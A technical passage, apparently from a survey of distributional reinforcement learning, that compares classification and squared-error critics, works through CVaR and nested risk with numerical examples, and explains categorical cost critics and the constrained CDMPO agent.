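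Farebrother and colleagues tested the effect of noise by adding random amounts to the rewards in a fixed dataset. As the noise increased, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. They also varied the randomness of the games. Their main experiments used "sticky actions", where the game repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time. Without sticky actions, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally, and both beat C51. (A figure caption states that HL-Gauss wins only in deterministic games, but this contradicts the text and the main results.)

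C51's loss is striking because its original win over DQN also came from deterministic games. The 2017 comparison might have turned out differently against this stronger baseline. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos also tested C51 in games where actions randomly failed. On a scale where random play scores 0% and DQN scores 100%, C51's average gain over DQN was 126 points but its median gain was only 21.5, so a few games accounted for much of the average gain.

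A changing policy also makes learning harder, because the target can jump when the agent switches to a different action. Farebrother and colleagues had the critic evaluate one fixed policy by using the next action recorded in the dataset, and most of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error vanished.

Another experiment isolated the effect of moving targets, using an image task with no actions or rewards. Networks predicted a number for each picture, and all the numbers rose in stages by up to 32. Networks with classification losses kept more of their ability to fit the new targets. Together, the two experiments suggest that classification helps most while the agent is still improving its policy, and that it may help much less when the policy is fixed.

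The remaining explanation is that learning the distribution gives the network better features. After training on Atari, Farebrother and colleagues froze every layer except the last and trained a new final layer from scratch. Agents did better with features learned under cross-entropy than under squared error, and best with HL-Gauss features. This supports the idea that C51 learns better features than DQN, but it weakens the claim that the improvement comes from predicting the full return distribution, because HL-Gauss learned better features without predicting it.

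### Do larger agents gain more?

Reinforcement learning often performs worse with larger networks when the critic uses squared error. Farebrother and colleagues trained a single network to play 40 Atari games from recorded data. With squared error, performance stopped improving as the network grew, whereas with HL-Gauss it kept rising. At 80 million parameters, HL-Gauss scored about 45% higher than the previous best result, from C51. In a simulated robot task with 17 kitchen objects, peak performance was 67% higher with HL-Gauss than with squared error. In another Atari experiment, however, HL-Gauss improved the score by about 30% regardless of how many extra modules the network had, so the benefit doesn't always grow with network size.

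In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained critics of up to a billion parameters on many robot tasks at once. With squared error, tasks with large rewards produce large errors and dominate training. Their agent, BRC, divides each task's rewards by the highest return achieved so far and uses C51's loss. On nine humanoid tasks, the C51 critic learned more evenly across tasks and performed better than a squared-error critic with the same normalisation, so normalisation alone doesn't explain the benefit.

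The larger critic contributed more than the loss, though. Nauman and colleagues tried every combination of three components: the C51 loss, a learned description of each task, and a larger, regularised critic. They credited each component with its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the components. The larger critic accounted for 62% of the improvement, and the other two components together accounted for 38%.

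Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a more direct comparison in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, SimbaV2, has a C51 critic and keeps the network's weights and features at a fixed length. They replaced the critic's categorical loss with squared error on 57 control tasks and left the rest of the agent unchanged. The table below gives scores relative to a reference level that differs for each group of tasks.

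| Tasks | Categorical loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (5) | 1.617 | 1.343 |
| MyoSuite (10) | 0.847 | 0.757 |
| DeepMind Control, easier (21) | 0.874 | 0.868 |
| DeepMind Control, harder (7) | 0.729 | 0.708 |
| HumanoidBench (14) | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| All (57) | 0.892 | 0.846 |

The overall difference is about 5%, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The five MuJoCo tasks account for about half of the total drop, and the MyoSuite tasks for another third. On the other 42 tasks, the choice of loss made almost no difference, although these include the humanoid and dog tasks that researchers consider hardest. Lee and colleagues say that the categorical critic and reward scaling help most where rewards vary widely, as in MuJoCo.

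Scaling the rewards mattered nearly as much as the loss. Without it, the overall score fell to 0.852. But Lee and colleagues found that scaling can harm a categorical critic. On easy tasks, the agent eventually gets a high return every time, so the variance of its returns shrinks. Dividing by this small variance can push the targets beyond the top of the grid, which makes learning collapse. SimbaV2 prevents this by also limiting the scaled returns to the grid's range.

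*D2 Actor Critic* (2025) reports a larger role for the critic on three locomotion tasks. Removing either the distributional critic or clipped double Q-learning clearly reduced performance, and removing both reduced it most. Clipped double Q-learning trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to reduce overestimation. However, replacing a C51-style critic with an ordinary one both changes the loss and removes the learned return distribution. The BRC and SimbaV2 comparisons have the same limitation, so all three show that categorical critics can help, but not whether the loss or the learned distribution is responsible.

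Recent papers still use both kinds of target. *XQCfD* (2026), which speeds up robot learning with existing data and policies, keeps C51's full projected distribution. *Start Classifying* (2026) uses HL-Gauss to train language models with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. It describes the critic as a classification-based way to learn a single value, and the rest of the algorithm uses only the mean.

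### What the loss does not explain

Quantile critics are the clearest evidence against the view that classification explains the whole benefit of learning the distribution. QR-DQN doesn't use cross-entropy, yet its median Atari score was higher than C51's. Learning many related quantities for each action may improve the network's features in a way that learning a single mean doesn't. However, QR-DQN's loss also has bounded slopes, which are one of the possible advantages of cross-entropy.

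The Gaussian critic that Xue and colleagues trained beat C51 without using classification. C51's range may have been poorly chosen, but this result is also hard to explain if classification is always the better way to train a critic. Distributional critics don't always help either, as Ma and colleagues showed in their robot-correction experiments.

Wang and others (2023) and Rowland and others (2023) argue on theoretical grounds that distributional methods also have statistical advantages unrelated to cross-entropy or the categorical grid. Farebrother and colleagues say their own findings don't contradict this. One argument applies when the best policy has an average cost close to zero. Suppose the total cost of a run lies between 0 and 1, with average μ. Its variance is then at most μ(1 − μ), which is tiny when μ is close to zero. The number of runs needed to estimate the average to a given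 precision is proportional to this variance. For a standard error of 0.01, an agent needs up to 2,500 runs when μ is 0.5, but only up to about 100 when μ is 0.01.

When a state's cost varies little, a table that averages its samples already estimates the mean more accurately. A neural network trained with squared error may not get this benefit, because its states share weights and squared error gives noisy states as much influence as predictable ones. A critic that learns the distribution can give more weight to errors in states whose cost hardly varies. Small-loss bounds formalise this benefit by guaranteeing smaller errors as the best achievable loss approaches zero. The advantage might not require a full return distribution, since cross-entropy on a single probability also gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. The Atari and robot experiments compare scores, so they can't show how much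 of any agent's gain comes from this effect.

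## How can an agent use the reward distribution to avoid risk?

To avoid risk, an agent can keep a distributional critic such as C51's but rank actions by a risk measure that gives more weight to bad returns than the mean does. This change is easy to program, but when an episode contains several decisions, the resulting policy may not be the safest one for the whole episode.

### Ranking actions by their worst returns

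Suppose one action always returns 5, while another returns 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.8. The second action has the higher mean, 8. For rewards, CVaR at level α averages the lowest fraction α of returns. At level 0.5, the second action has a CVaR of (0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 6, which is still above 5. At level 0.25, its CVaR is (0.05 × 10)/0.25 = 2, which is below 5. An agent that maximizes CVaR therefore switches to the certain 5 once α falls below 0.4.

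*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to the networks introduced in an earlier section. To estimate the CVaR of a reward, the agent draws the quantile levels τ uniformly between 0 and α instead of between 0 and 1. For other attitudes to risk, it uses a different function β to map each uniformly drawn τ to a new level β(τ). The average return at these new levels is called a distortion risk measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the designer's task as choosing which quantiles to average and how to weight them.

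The table applies several distortions to the risky action above. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

| Rule | β(τ) | Value of the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | τ | 8.0 |
| CVaR at level 0.25 | 0.25τ | 2.0 |
| Wang, η = −0.75 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η) | 5.4 |
| Power, η = −2 | 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/3) | 5.1 |
| Prospect theory, η = 0.71 | τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η) | 8.6 |

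CVaR ignores every return above its level, whereas Wang's rule gives good returns a small weight. The power rule with η = −2 is the average of the worst of three independent returns. The last rule uses a curve that psychologists fitted to people's choices between gambles. People tend to give rare extremes too much weight, but applying the curve to τ in this way gives them too little. (The paper also writes the distorted average as an integral weighted by β, where it should use the inverse of β. For CVaR, the printed integral would give α times the mean.)

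The critic still learns the full distribution with the same loss. The distortion changes only how the agent chooses actions, both when it acts and when it picks the next action for the Bellman target.

Dabney and colleagues tested the rules on six Atari games. Two risk-averse policies had much higher average scores than the ordinary one on Asterix and Assault, although the stricter of them, CVaR at level 0.1, scored somewhat lower on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking policy did clearly worse than the ordinary one on three of the six games. All of these results are averages, so they don't show whether caution made bad games rarer. The researchers could not explain the gains, but one of their suggestions is that a cautious agent stays alive longer, which earns more points in many games.

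### A preference that reverses

In this example, outcomes are costs, so CVaR averages the highest ones. With probability 1/2, an episode costs 10 and ends. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a sure cost of 4 and a fair coin toss between costs of 0 and 6. The agent's objective is to minimize CVaR at level 0.8.

Judged from the start, the worst 80% of outcomes include all the episodes that cost 10, which have probability 0.5, and another 0.3 of probability from the rest. With the sure cost, the CVaR is

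(0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4) / 0.8 = 7.75.

With the coin, it is

(0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.8 = 8.125.

The agent should therefore plan to take the sure cost. But if it recalculates the CVaR when it reaches the choice, the coin toss has a CVaR of (0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 0)/0.8 = 3.75, which is lower than the sure cost of 4. An agent that recalculates CVaR in each state will therefore toss the coin and follow the policy with the worse CVaR over the whole episode.

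The preference reverses because the two calculations include different shares of the later outcomes. From the start, the tail includes only 0.3 of the later state's 0.5 probability, which means the worst 60% of the outcomes there. At level 0.6, the coin scores 5 and the sure cost is still 4, so the agent would have chosen correctly if it had changed its level from 0.8 to 0.6 on reaching the second state. The right level depends on what else could have happened in the episode, which the agent can't tell from the current state alone.

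### Static and nested risk

Static CVaR applies the risk measure once, to the total for the whole episode. Nested CVaR, also called dynamic CVaR, applies it at every step to the immediate cost plus the discounted nested value of the next state:

D(s) = min over a of CVaR[ c + γD(s′) ].

Ruszczyński developed this approach and gave a value iteration method for it in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2010). A nested agent never reverses its preferences, because it plans with the same values it will later use to act. In the example, the later state has a nested value of 3.75, so the value at the start is (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 3.75)/0.8 = 7.66. The agent plans to toss the coin and does so. However, the true CVaR of that plan is 8.125, so the nested value understates its risk.

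Nested CVaR can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of a collision that costs 1. The average total cost is 1, and the static CVaR at level 0.1 is about 2.8. The nested CVaR is 10, because the worst 10% of outcomes at each step are all collisions. An agent that minimises nested CVaR therefore plans for a collision at every step.

Static CVaR suits someone who bears the total cost and judges its risk from the start, such as an owner who pays for a robot's damage at the end of each shift. It gives less protection to anyone who cares about what happens after a bad beginning. Nested CVaR guards against bad outcomes from every state onward, which matters if someone may reassess the plan at any time. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, Lim and Malik (2022) find nested CVaR hard to interpret and warn that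 it can be too optimistic in some problems and too conservative in others.

Lim and Malik prove that the rule Dabney and colleagues used, which compares the CVaR of all remaining returns in each state, in general optimises neither of these two measures. Their counterexamples work for a range of probabilities, and the numbers below are one valid choice.

In this example, the CVaR level is 0.4 and the outcomes are rewards. With probability 1/2, the episode ends with a reward of 1. Otherwise, the agent can take a certain 0.01 or gamble on 0 or 1 with equal probability. The worst 40% of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so an agent following the rule takes the 0.01. The static CVaR from the start is then 0.01. If the agent gambled instead, only a quarter of all episodes would return 0, and the CVaR would be 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. The rule therefore makes the agent far too cautious here, whereas in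 the coin example it made the agent take too much risk.

For the nested measure, suppose the agent must choose at the start between a certain 0.01 and the same two-stage gamble, with no choices later. Under the rule, the gamble's calculated value is 0.375, so the agent takes it. Under the nested measure, the gamble is worth 0, because the second stage is worth 0 and the worst 40% of first-stage outcomes always lead to it. The best policy under the nested measure is therefore to take the certain 0.01.

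### Carrying the past in the state

To minimise static CVaR, an agent may have to act differently in the same situation depending on what it has already paid. Change the coin example so that the unlucky half of episodes cost 10 but continue, and the agent faces the same choice whether or not it has paid. There are four simple plans:

| After paying 10 | After paying nothing | CVaR at level 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
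| Sure cost | Sure cost | 10.25 |
| Coin | Coin | 10 |
| Coin | Sure cost | 9.625 |
| Sure cost | Coin | 10.625 |

The best plan is to toss the coin only after paying 10. An agent that cannot remember whether it has paid can do no better than 10, even if it chooses at random.

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, showed that adding a number to the state solves this problem. ("Average value at risk" is another name for CVaR.) Their method relies on the formula from the first section that finds CVaR by minimising over a trial threshold ν. If ν is fixed, the best policy is simply the one with the smallest average excess of cost above ν, and ordinary dynamic programming can find it as long as the agent knows how much of ν is left. The state therefore becomes the pair (s, ν), and after each cost c the agent updates the allowance:

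ν′ = (ν − c)/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the remaining allowance in the units of the next step.

The best starting allowance in the modified example is 4. If the agent has incurred no cost so far, it takes the sure cost, which uses up the allowance exactly, whereas the coin exceeds it by 1 on average. If it has already incurred a cost of 10, the allowance is −6 and every further cost adds to the excess. The agent then minimises the average cost and tosses the coin, which costs 3 on average instead of 4. More generally, an agent that minimises static CVaR stops being cautious once its allowance is gone, which a designer may not expect from a "risk-averse" policy.

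The agent also has to find the best starting allowance, ν. Lim and Malik describe an iterative procedure suggested by Bäuerle and Ott. The agent solves for the best policy at a given ν, resets ν to the matching quantile of that policy's total, and repeats. This procedure can stop before reaching the best allowance. In the original example, where a cost of 10 ends the episode, the coin is the best choice at ν = 0. The 0.2 quantile of the coin plan's cost is also 0, so the procedure stops there with a CVaR of 8.125, although ν = 4 gives 7.75. Trying a range of starting allowances would avoid this problem.

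The extra number also makes learning harder. The agent may need to experience the same transition under many allowances, and in this formulation it gets a learning signal only when the episode ends. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) criticises this sparse signal and notes that a more recent distributional method has the same weakness.

Lim and Malik reduce the burden by storing one return distribution for each state and action, as usual, and using the threshold only to act. For rewards, their agent works as follows:

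1. In the first state, it chooses the action with the highest CVaR and sets a threshold x to the α quantile of that action's return.
2. After each reward r, it replaces x with (x − r)/γ.
3. In every later state, it chooses the action whose return falls below x by the smallest average amount.

In the 0.01 example, the correct distributions give a starting threshold of 1. In the second state, the gamble falls short of that threshold by 0.5 on average and the certain reward falls short by 0.99, so the agent correctly gambles.

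The method selects the right actions if the stored distributions belong to a unique optimal policy that needs no memory. If the best action depends on the threshold, one distribution per action isn't enough in general. It's also not known whether the agent will learn the right distributions from any starting point, although the researchers saw convergence on simple problems. They report that the method achieved better CVaR than the per-state rule on both synthetic and real data.

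### Dynamic programming on the larger state

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, store a separate return distribution for every combination of state and stock, their term for the accumulated reward. The designer chooses the stock's starting value, c₀, and each reward r changes it from c to (c + r)/γ, so the stock is the negative of Lim and Malik's threshold.

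They also worked out which goals this kind of dynamic programming can handle. The main condition is that if one set of continuations is at least as good as another in every state, it must stay at least as good when chance decides which state the agent reaches. CVaR does not meet this condition. Under CVaR, the coin is better than the sure cost when the agent is certain to face the choice, but worse when there is a 50% chance of a cost of 10 instead. The average of any fixed function of the total does meet the condition, so the agent can optimise CVaR indirectly by maximising the average of min(c₀ + return, 0) and then searching over c₀.

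With discounting, the goal must also rank outcomes in the same order after every return is multiplied by γ. For episodes of unlimited length, the proofs also require that a small change in the distribution has only a small effect on the goal. The researchers illustrate what can go wrong otherwise with an agent whose goal is to maximise the probability of a positive return. At each step, it can either collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and receive nothing. Waiting one more step never lowers the probability of eventually collecting the reward, so waiting always looks as good as collecting it now, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting never collects anything.

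The substitute goal for CVaR meets all the conditions. If the policy is close enough to optimal for that goal, a search over c₀ in steps of ε finds a CVaR within 4ε of the best possible value. The designer must choose a range of c₀ wide enough to contain the answer, but the theory doesn't give the width needed. Ávila Pires and colleagues note that without the stock, dynamic programming can optimise only the mean return and averages of exponential functions of the return, at least for finite, undiscounted episodes.

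The stock has uses beyond avoiding risk. If the goal is to bring the stock as close to zero as possible and each apple is worth 1, the same agent collects three apples when its stock starts at −3 and two when it starts at −2. The researchers combined the stock with a quantile critic in an agent called DηN, and a single trained copy could reach a range of requested scores in the Atari game Pong. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) extends the approach to spectral risk measures, which combine CVaRs at several levels.

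### A budget that lasts across episodes

An earlier agent used C51's distributions to keep track of money from one episode to the next. Serrano-Cuevas, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *Learning on a Budget Using Distributional RL*, consider an agent that repeats a task until its budget runs out, like a trader who loses the job after losing too much. They avoided adding the budget to C51's state because this would multiply the number of states. Their agent first trains C51 as usual and then uses the learned probabilities to work out how much it is worth to start an episode with a budget b:

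Q(b, a) = Σ_i p_i(a) [ z_i + γ_e max over a′ of Q(b + z_i, a′) ].

Each atom z_i is a possible change in the budget, p_i(a) is its probability at the start of an episode, and γ_e discounts later episodes.

The paper's test world has five cells in a row. Going right always returns 4. Going left returns 10 or, if the agent meets a danger on the way, −5. If the danger has a probability of 0.2 and γ_e is 0.9, going left has the higher mean, 7. Under the paper's quick approximation, an agent that survives the current episode earns the best mean in every later one, which is worth 0.9 × 7/0.1 = 63. With no budget, an agent that goes left survives with probability 0.8, so going left is worth 7 + 0.8 × 63 = 57.4, and going right is better at 4 + 63 = 67. With a budget above 5, the agent survives either way, so going left is better at 7 + 63 = 70.

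In a 15-episode demonstration, the budget-aware agent played safe twice, took the risk and lost, played safe twice more, and then took risks successfully. An agent that always went left ran out of budget in the first episode. The budget-aware agent also gambled when it started between 4 and 10 in debt, because only the return of 10 could bring it back above zero. The agent that had already paid 10 in the coin example gambled for a similar reason.

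This shows that a categorical critic can support decisions that a mean cannot, though the test environment was very small. C51 also learned its distributions without using the budget, so it couldn't learn a more cautious route within an episode. Serrano-Cuevas and colleagues suggest alternating between the two stages to fix this.

### Following the slope of CVaR

An agent can also adjust its policy directly to lower the static CVaR. Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024), in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, do this with a categorical critic for costs. If w stands for the policy's weights and q for the quantile at 1 − α, the slope of the CVaR is

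(1/α) Σ_i (z_i − q) ∇_w p_i, summed over the atoms above q.

For example, suppose an accident has a cost of 200 and a probability of 0.05, and nothing else has a cost. At level 0.1, q is 0 and the CVaR is 100. If a policy change raises the accident probability by 0.01, the CVaR rises by 0.01 × 200/0.1 = 20, while the average cost rises by only 2.

The algorithm provably reaches a policy where this slope is close to zero, even if the agent updates its critic only a limited number of times between policy changes. That policy may not be the best one. The proof assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and that small policy changes don't move the quantile to another atom.

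Their bound guarantees that the grid's effect on the best CVaR stays below ε with about (V_max − V_min)²/(α²(1 − γ)ε²) atoms. For a range of 20, α = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is 4 million atoms. The splitting calculation in the section on convergence shows that about 225 are enough if no value leaves the grid, because restricting an error to the worst tenth of outcomes can raise its root mean square by at most a factor of √10. With 51 atoms, the same calculation allows an error of up to 4.5.

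Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a nine-cell grid with a cliff. A short route costs 40 but has a 20% chance of a fall, and a safe route always costs 60. At CVaR level 0.1, the agent learned the safe route. At level 1, where CVaR equals the mean, its costs varied widely. The algorithm needed about a quarter as many sampled runs as a method that estimates the slope without a learned distribution, but slightly more computing time.

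Yu and colleagues search only for policies that depend on the current state. Such a policy is enough in the cliff example, because the safe route needs no memory. In the modified coin example, however, it cannot get below a CVaR of 10, while an agent that remembers its costs can reach 9.625.

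## How is a categorical critic built for costs and used in a constrained agent?

A constrained agent can train a second categorical critic on the same transitions as its reward critic, using costs instead of rewards. The projection and the cross-entropy loss stay the same, but costs need a different grid and a different rule for the next action. The designer also has to express the cost limit in the critic's units, and a mistake in the grid, the rule or the limit can make a dangerous policy look safe.

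### The cost target

The cost return Z_c obeys the distributional Bellman equation with a cost C in place of the reward:

Z_c(s, a) =ᴰ C(s, a) + γ_c Z_c(S′, A′).

Costs can have their own discount factor, γ_c, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026). A γ_c closer to 1 gives more weight to distant accidents. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports that one family of safe agents did better with a cost discount of 0.999, while its reward discount was 0.99.

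When the agent observes a cost c, the projected target puts on atom i the probability

m_i = Σ_j [ 1 − |clip(c + γ_c z_j) − z_i| / Δz ]₀¹ · p_j(s′, a′).

C51 would set a′ to the action with the highest mean return. A cost critic can't set a′ to the action with the highest or lowest cost, because the agent doesn't act on cost alone. *Safety Modulation* (2025) explains that costs are a by-product of actions the agent takes for reward. For example, the policy might take a fast route with a cost of 30 when a slow route has a cost of 2. A target built on the lowest-cost action would use the slow route's cost, and the critic would predict the costs of a policy that the agent doesn't follow. The agent therefore draws a′ from its current policy and can use the same a′ for both the reward and cost critics. *XQCfD* already draws the next action this way for its reward critic, so its target formula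 also works for costs, with c in place of r.

If costs are never negative, the grid should start at zero. C51's usual range of −10 to 10 would waste 25 of its 51 atoms on impossible values. An atom at exactly zero also helps, because most of the probability may be there. After a safe step, the cost c is 0, so the Bellman update leaves this atom at 0 whatever the discount. The critic can then carry a prediction of no cost back through hundreds of safe steps without the projection spreading its probability to other atoms.

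The rounding bug in C51's published pseudocode causes much larger errors for costs than for rewards. The code drops any probability that lands exactly on an atom, and after every safe step that includes all the probability at zero. Suppose the atoms are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and their probabilities in the next state are 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. After a safe step with γ_c = 0.99, the code would keep only 0.2 of the probability. A critic trained on that target would learn a mean cost of 18.3 instead of 3.7.

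### Reading the mean and CVaR from the atoms

The mean of this distribution is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 3.7. To find the CVaR at level α, the agent starts at the highest atom and works down until it has collected a total probability of α. In symbols, atom i contributes

w_i = min( p_i, max(0, α − Σ_{k>i} p_k) ),

and the CVaR is (1/α) Σ w_i z_i. At level 0.1, the agent collects 0.02 at 40, 0.03 at 30 and 0.05 at 20, so the CVaR is (0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0)/0.1 = 27. At level 0.15, it also takes half of the probability at 10, and the CVaR falls to 21.3.

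A designer who reuses a reward critic's CVaR code for costs must change it to average the highest outcomes instead of the lowest. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019), for example, uses C51's atoms to seek a high CVaR of the reward, so it averages the lowest outcomes. On the cost distribution above, that calculation would give 0 at level 0.1.

The critic predicts a separate distribution for each state, but a cost limit usually applies to whole episodes, which may start in different states. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) learns one distribution for the return and one for each cost, and measures risk by averaging the CVaRs computed for each starting state. It presents this as the more cautious choice, since the average of several CVaRs is never below the CVaR of an averaged cost. But each episode has only one starting state, so the costs of different starts don't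 average out within it. Suppose half of all episodes start where the cost is always 0, and the other half start where it is always 200. At level 0.5, the average of the two CVaRs is 100, but the worst half of all episodes cost 200. To get 200, the agent must average the atoms' probabilities over the starting states before computing the CVaR.

### Where should the grid end?

If the grid in the example stopped at 20, the critic would move the probability at 30 and 40 down to 20. The mean would drop from 3.7 to 3.0 and the CVaR at level 0.1 from 27 to 20. An agent with a CVaR limit of 25 would then accept a policy that violates the limit. The error also spreads to earlier states. The true discounted cost ten safe steps before a cost of 40 is 36.2, but a critic that clipped the 40 to 20 would predict 18.1.

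The tail matters even when the limit is on average cost, because clipping the tail lowers the mean. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) used six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark, to test agents that infer their constraints from preferences. It attributes its own method's success in meeting a limit on average cost to a better match with the true cost distribution, especially the heavy tail.

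Splitting probability between atoms has the opposite effect to clipping. It keeps the mean and moves probability outwards, so it can raise the CVaR but never lower it. Suppose a robot incurs a wear cost of 0.025 at every step forever, with γ_c = 0.99, so that its discounted cost is 2.5. A critic with 51 atoms from 0 to 100 settles on a probability of 0.75 at 2 and 0.25 at 4. Its mean is correct, but its CVaR at level 0.1 is 4 instead of 2.5. The projected operator that Rowland and colleagues analysed repeats this splitting at every step, and the artificial standard deviation on this grid can reach 7.1, by the calculation in the section on convergence.

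A grid that is too wide therefore makes the agent too cautious, while one that is too narrow can make the critic underestimate the cost of accidents. A wide grid with more atoms is safer. With costs of at most 1 per step and γ_c = 0.99, no discounted cost exceeds 100, so a grid up to 100 never clips. If the designer knows that the robot can stay in a hazard for at most 50 steps and won't meet another soon afterwards, a grid up to 40 is enough, because 50 consecutive costs of 1 have a discounted total of 39.5. A large probability on the top atom suggests that the grid ends too low, as in the clipped example, where that atom held a tenth of the probability.

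### Converting a limit per episode

Safety benchmarks usually set a limit on the total cost of an episode, whereas the critic predicts a discounted sum. In Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, the usual limit is 25 over 1,000 steps. If costs arrive evenly over an episode of T steps, a total of d corresponds to a discounted cost at the start of

d_γ = d (1 − γ_c^T) / (T(1 − γ_c)).

For γ_c = 0.99, this gives 2.5. If the designer compared the critic's prediction with 25 instead, the agent could incur an average cost of 0.25 per step, or 250 per episode. For γ_c = 0.999, the converted limit is 15.8.

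When costs arrive unevenly, as they often do, a prediction from the starting state can be misleading. A cost of 25 at step 500 has a discounted value of only 0.16 at the start. The agent can avoid this problem by averaging the critic's predictions over all the states it visits. The prediction at each state before the cost includes it with a weight that shrinks with distance, and these weights add up to about 100. The average over the 1,000 states is therefore 2.48, close to the converted limit of 2.5. Only costs near the beginning of an episode count for less, because few states come before them.

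This conversion works for an average but not for CVaR, because no single factor converts the CVaR of short stretches into the CVaR of full episodes. At γ_c = 0.99, a prediction mostly covers the next few hundred steps. If collisions are independent, stretches with many collisions and stretches with few partly cancel out over a full episode, so the worst tenth of episodes is proportionally closer to the average than the worst tenth of short stretches.

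Huang and colleagues convert in the other direction. Their planner adds up the predicted costs of 15 imagined steps, divides by 15 and multiplies by the length of the episode. In an episode of 1,000 steps, one predicted collision then counts as about 67, far above their limit of 2. The planner therefore favors plans with almost no predicted collisions, even though the limit allows two in a whole episode.

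Another option is to leave the limit out of training. In a baseline experiment in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), the actor's penalty is always five times a Gaussian critic's estimate of the worst discounted costs. The limit of 25 is used only after training, when the researchers measure the total costs of 100 test episodes. The limit therefore needs no conversion, but the penalty's weight can't adjust when the agent takes too much or too little risk.

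### CDMPO, a complete agent with categorical costs

In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) built CDMPO, a constrained agent with categorical critics for both reward and cost. It extends the MPO method from an earlier section, in which the actor learns to imitate a weighted sample of its own actions. They argue that an inaccurate cost critic leads the agent to misjudge whether it meets the cost limit, which also makes the Lagrange multiplier unstable. Each critic learns a full distribution, and the agent uses the means, Q(s, a) for reward and C(s, a) for cost.

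The cost critic's loss adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy, L_TD:

L_C = L_TD + β ( E_stored[C(s, a)] − E_π[C(s, a)] ).

The first average is over actions in the agent's memory, and the second is over actions the current policy would take in the same states. Minimising the penalty lowers the predicted cost of the stored actions and raises the predicted cost of the policy's new ones, so the agent treats unfamiliar actions as more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea from conservative Q-learning, which lowers the predicted return of unfamiliar actions.

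The penalty also changes the shape of the cost distribution. The slope of the mean cost C with respect to the network output for atom i is p_i(z_i − C). In the five-atom example, this is −2.96 for atom 0 and between 0.63 and 0.82 for the others. Raising the predicted cost therefore moves probability from the zero-cost atom to every costly atom, even those for accidents that never happen. A CVaR computed from this critic would include the distortion. The slope is also proportional to the scale of the costs, so if all costs are multiplied by ten, β must be divided by ten to keep the same balance with the cross-entropy.

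As a second precaution, CDMPO samples n actions from its policy while exploring and carries out the one with the lowest predicted mean cost. Only these chosen actions enter its memory, so the penalty compares them with the policy's usual actions. The Bellman target still draws its next action from the unfiltered policy, so if the filter works, the critic will predict more cost than the agent incurs during exploration.

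To improve the policy, the agent gives each sampled action a weight that depends on both critics:

q(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp( (Q(s, a) − λC(s, a)) / η ).

The limit d cancels because λd is the same for every action. Suppose one action has Q = 10 and C = 5, another has Q = 8 and C = 1, the policy is equally likely to take either, and η = 2. With λ = 0, the first action gets a weight of 0.73. With λ = 1, the first action scores 5 and the second scores 7, so the first action's weight falls to 0.27. The agent adjusts η to limit how far q can move from the old policy. It then trains the actor to imitate q and limits how much the actor can change in one update.

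### Damping the multiplier

The simple rule for λ from the first section can overshoot, because λ keeps rising until the cost drops below the limit and then takes time to come down. CDMPO uses a controller instead:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

Here Δ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, D is its latest increase (or zero if it fell), I summarises past values of Δ, and the three K's are fixed weights. A standard controller would add Δ to I at every update. CDMPO uses a weighted average:

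I ← I + w(Δ − I).

Suppose the cost is 50 above the limit for ten updates and then stays 5 below it. A plain sum of these differences reaches 500 and takes another 100 updates to return to zero. With w = 0.1, the weighted average reaches only 33 and returns to zero after another 20 updates.

The controller recovers quickly, but it can leave the cost steadily above the limit. If the excess Δ stays constant, I settles at Δ, and λ becomes (K_P + K_I)Δ. λ then stays above zero only if the agent keeps exceeding the limit. In the delivery-robot example from the first section, the right λ was 0.12. If K_P + K_I were 0.01, the cost would have to stay 12 above the limit. Zhang and colleagues criticise a controller with only the K_P term for this kind of steady error, but their weighted average doesn't remove it.

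Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode also uses a different rule, I ← I + w max(0, Δ − I), so I can rise but never fall. A bad period early in training could then leave λ too high for the rest of the run. They report that their controller met the limit with good reward on one task, while an ordinary controller often broke it. It isn't clear which of the two rules they used.

### What the CDMPO experiments found

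Zhang and colleagues tested six algorithms on two Safety Gym tasks in which a simulated car or a simpler "point" robot drives to a series of goals. Touching the hazards or pillars in the way incurs a cost. The cost limit was 25, and they trained each algorithm for 10 million steps in four separate runs. CDMPO earned the most reward. WCSAC, an agent that limits the tail of a Gaussian cost distribution, came close to CDMPO on violations but earned much less reward.

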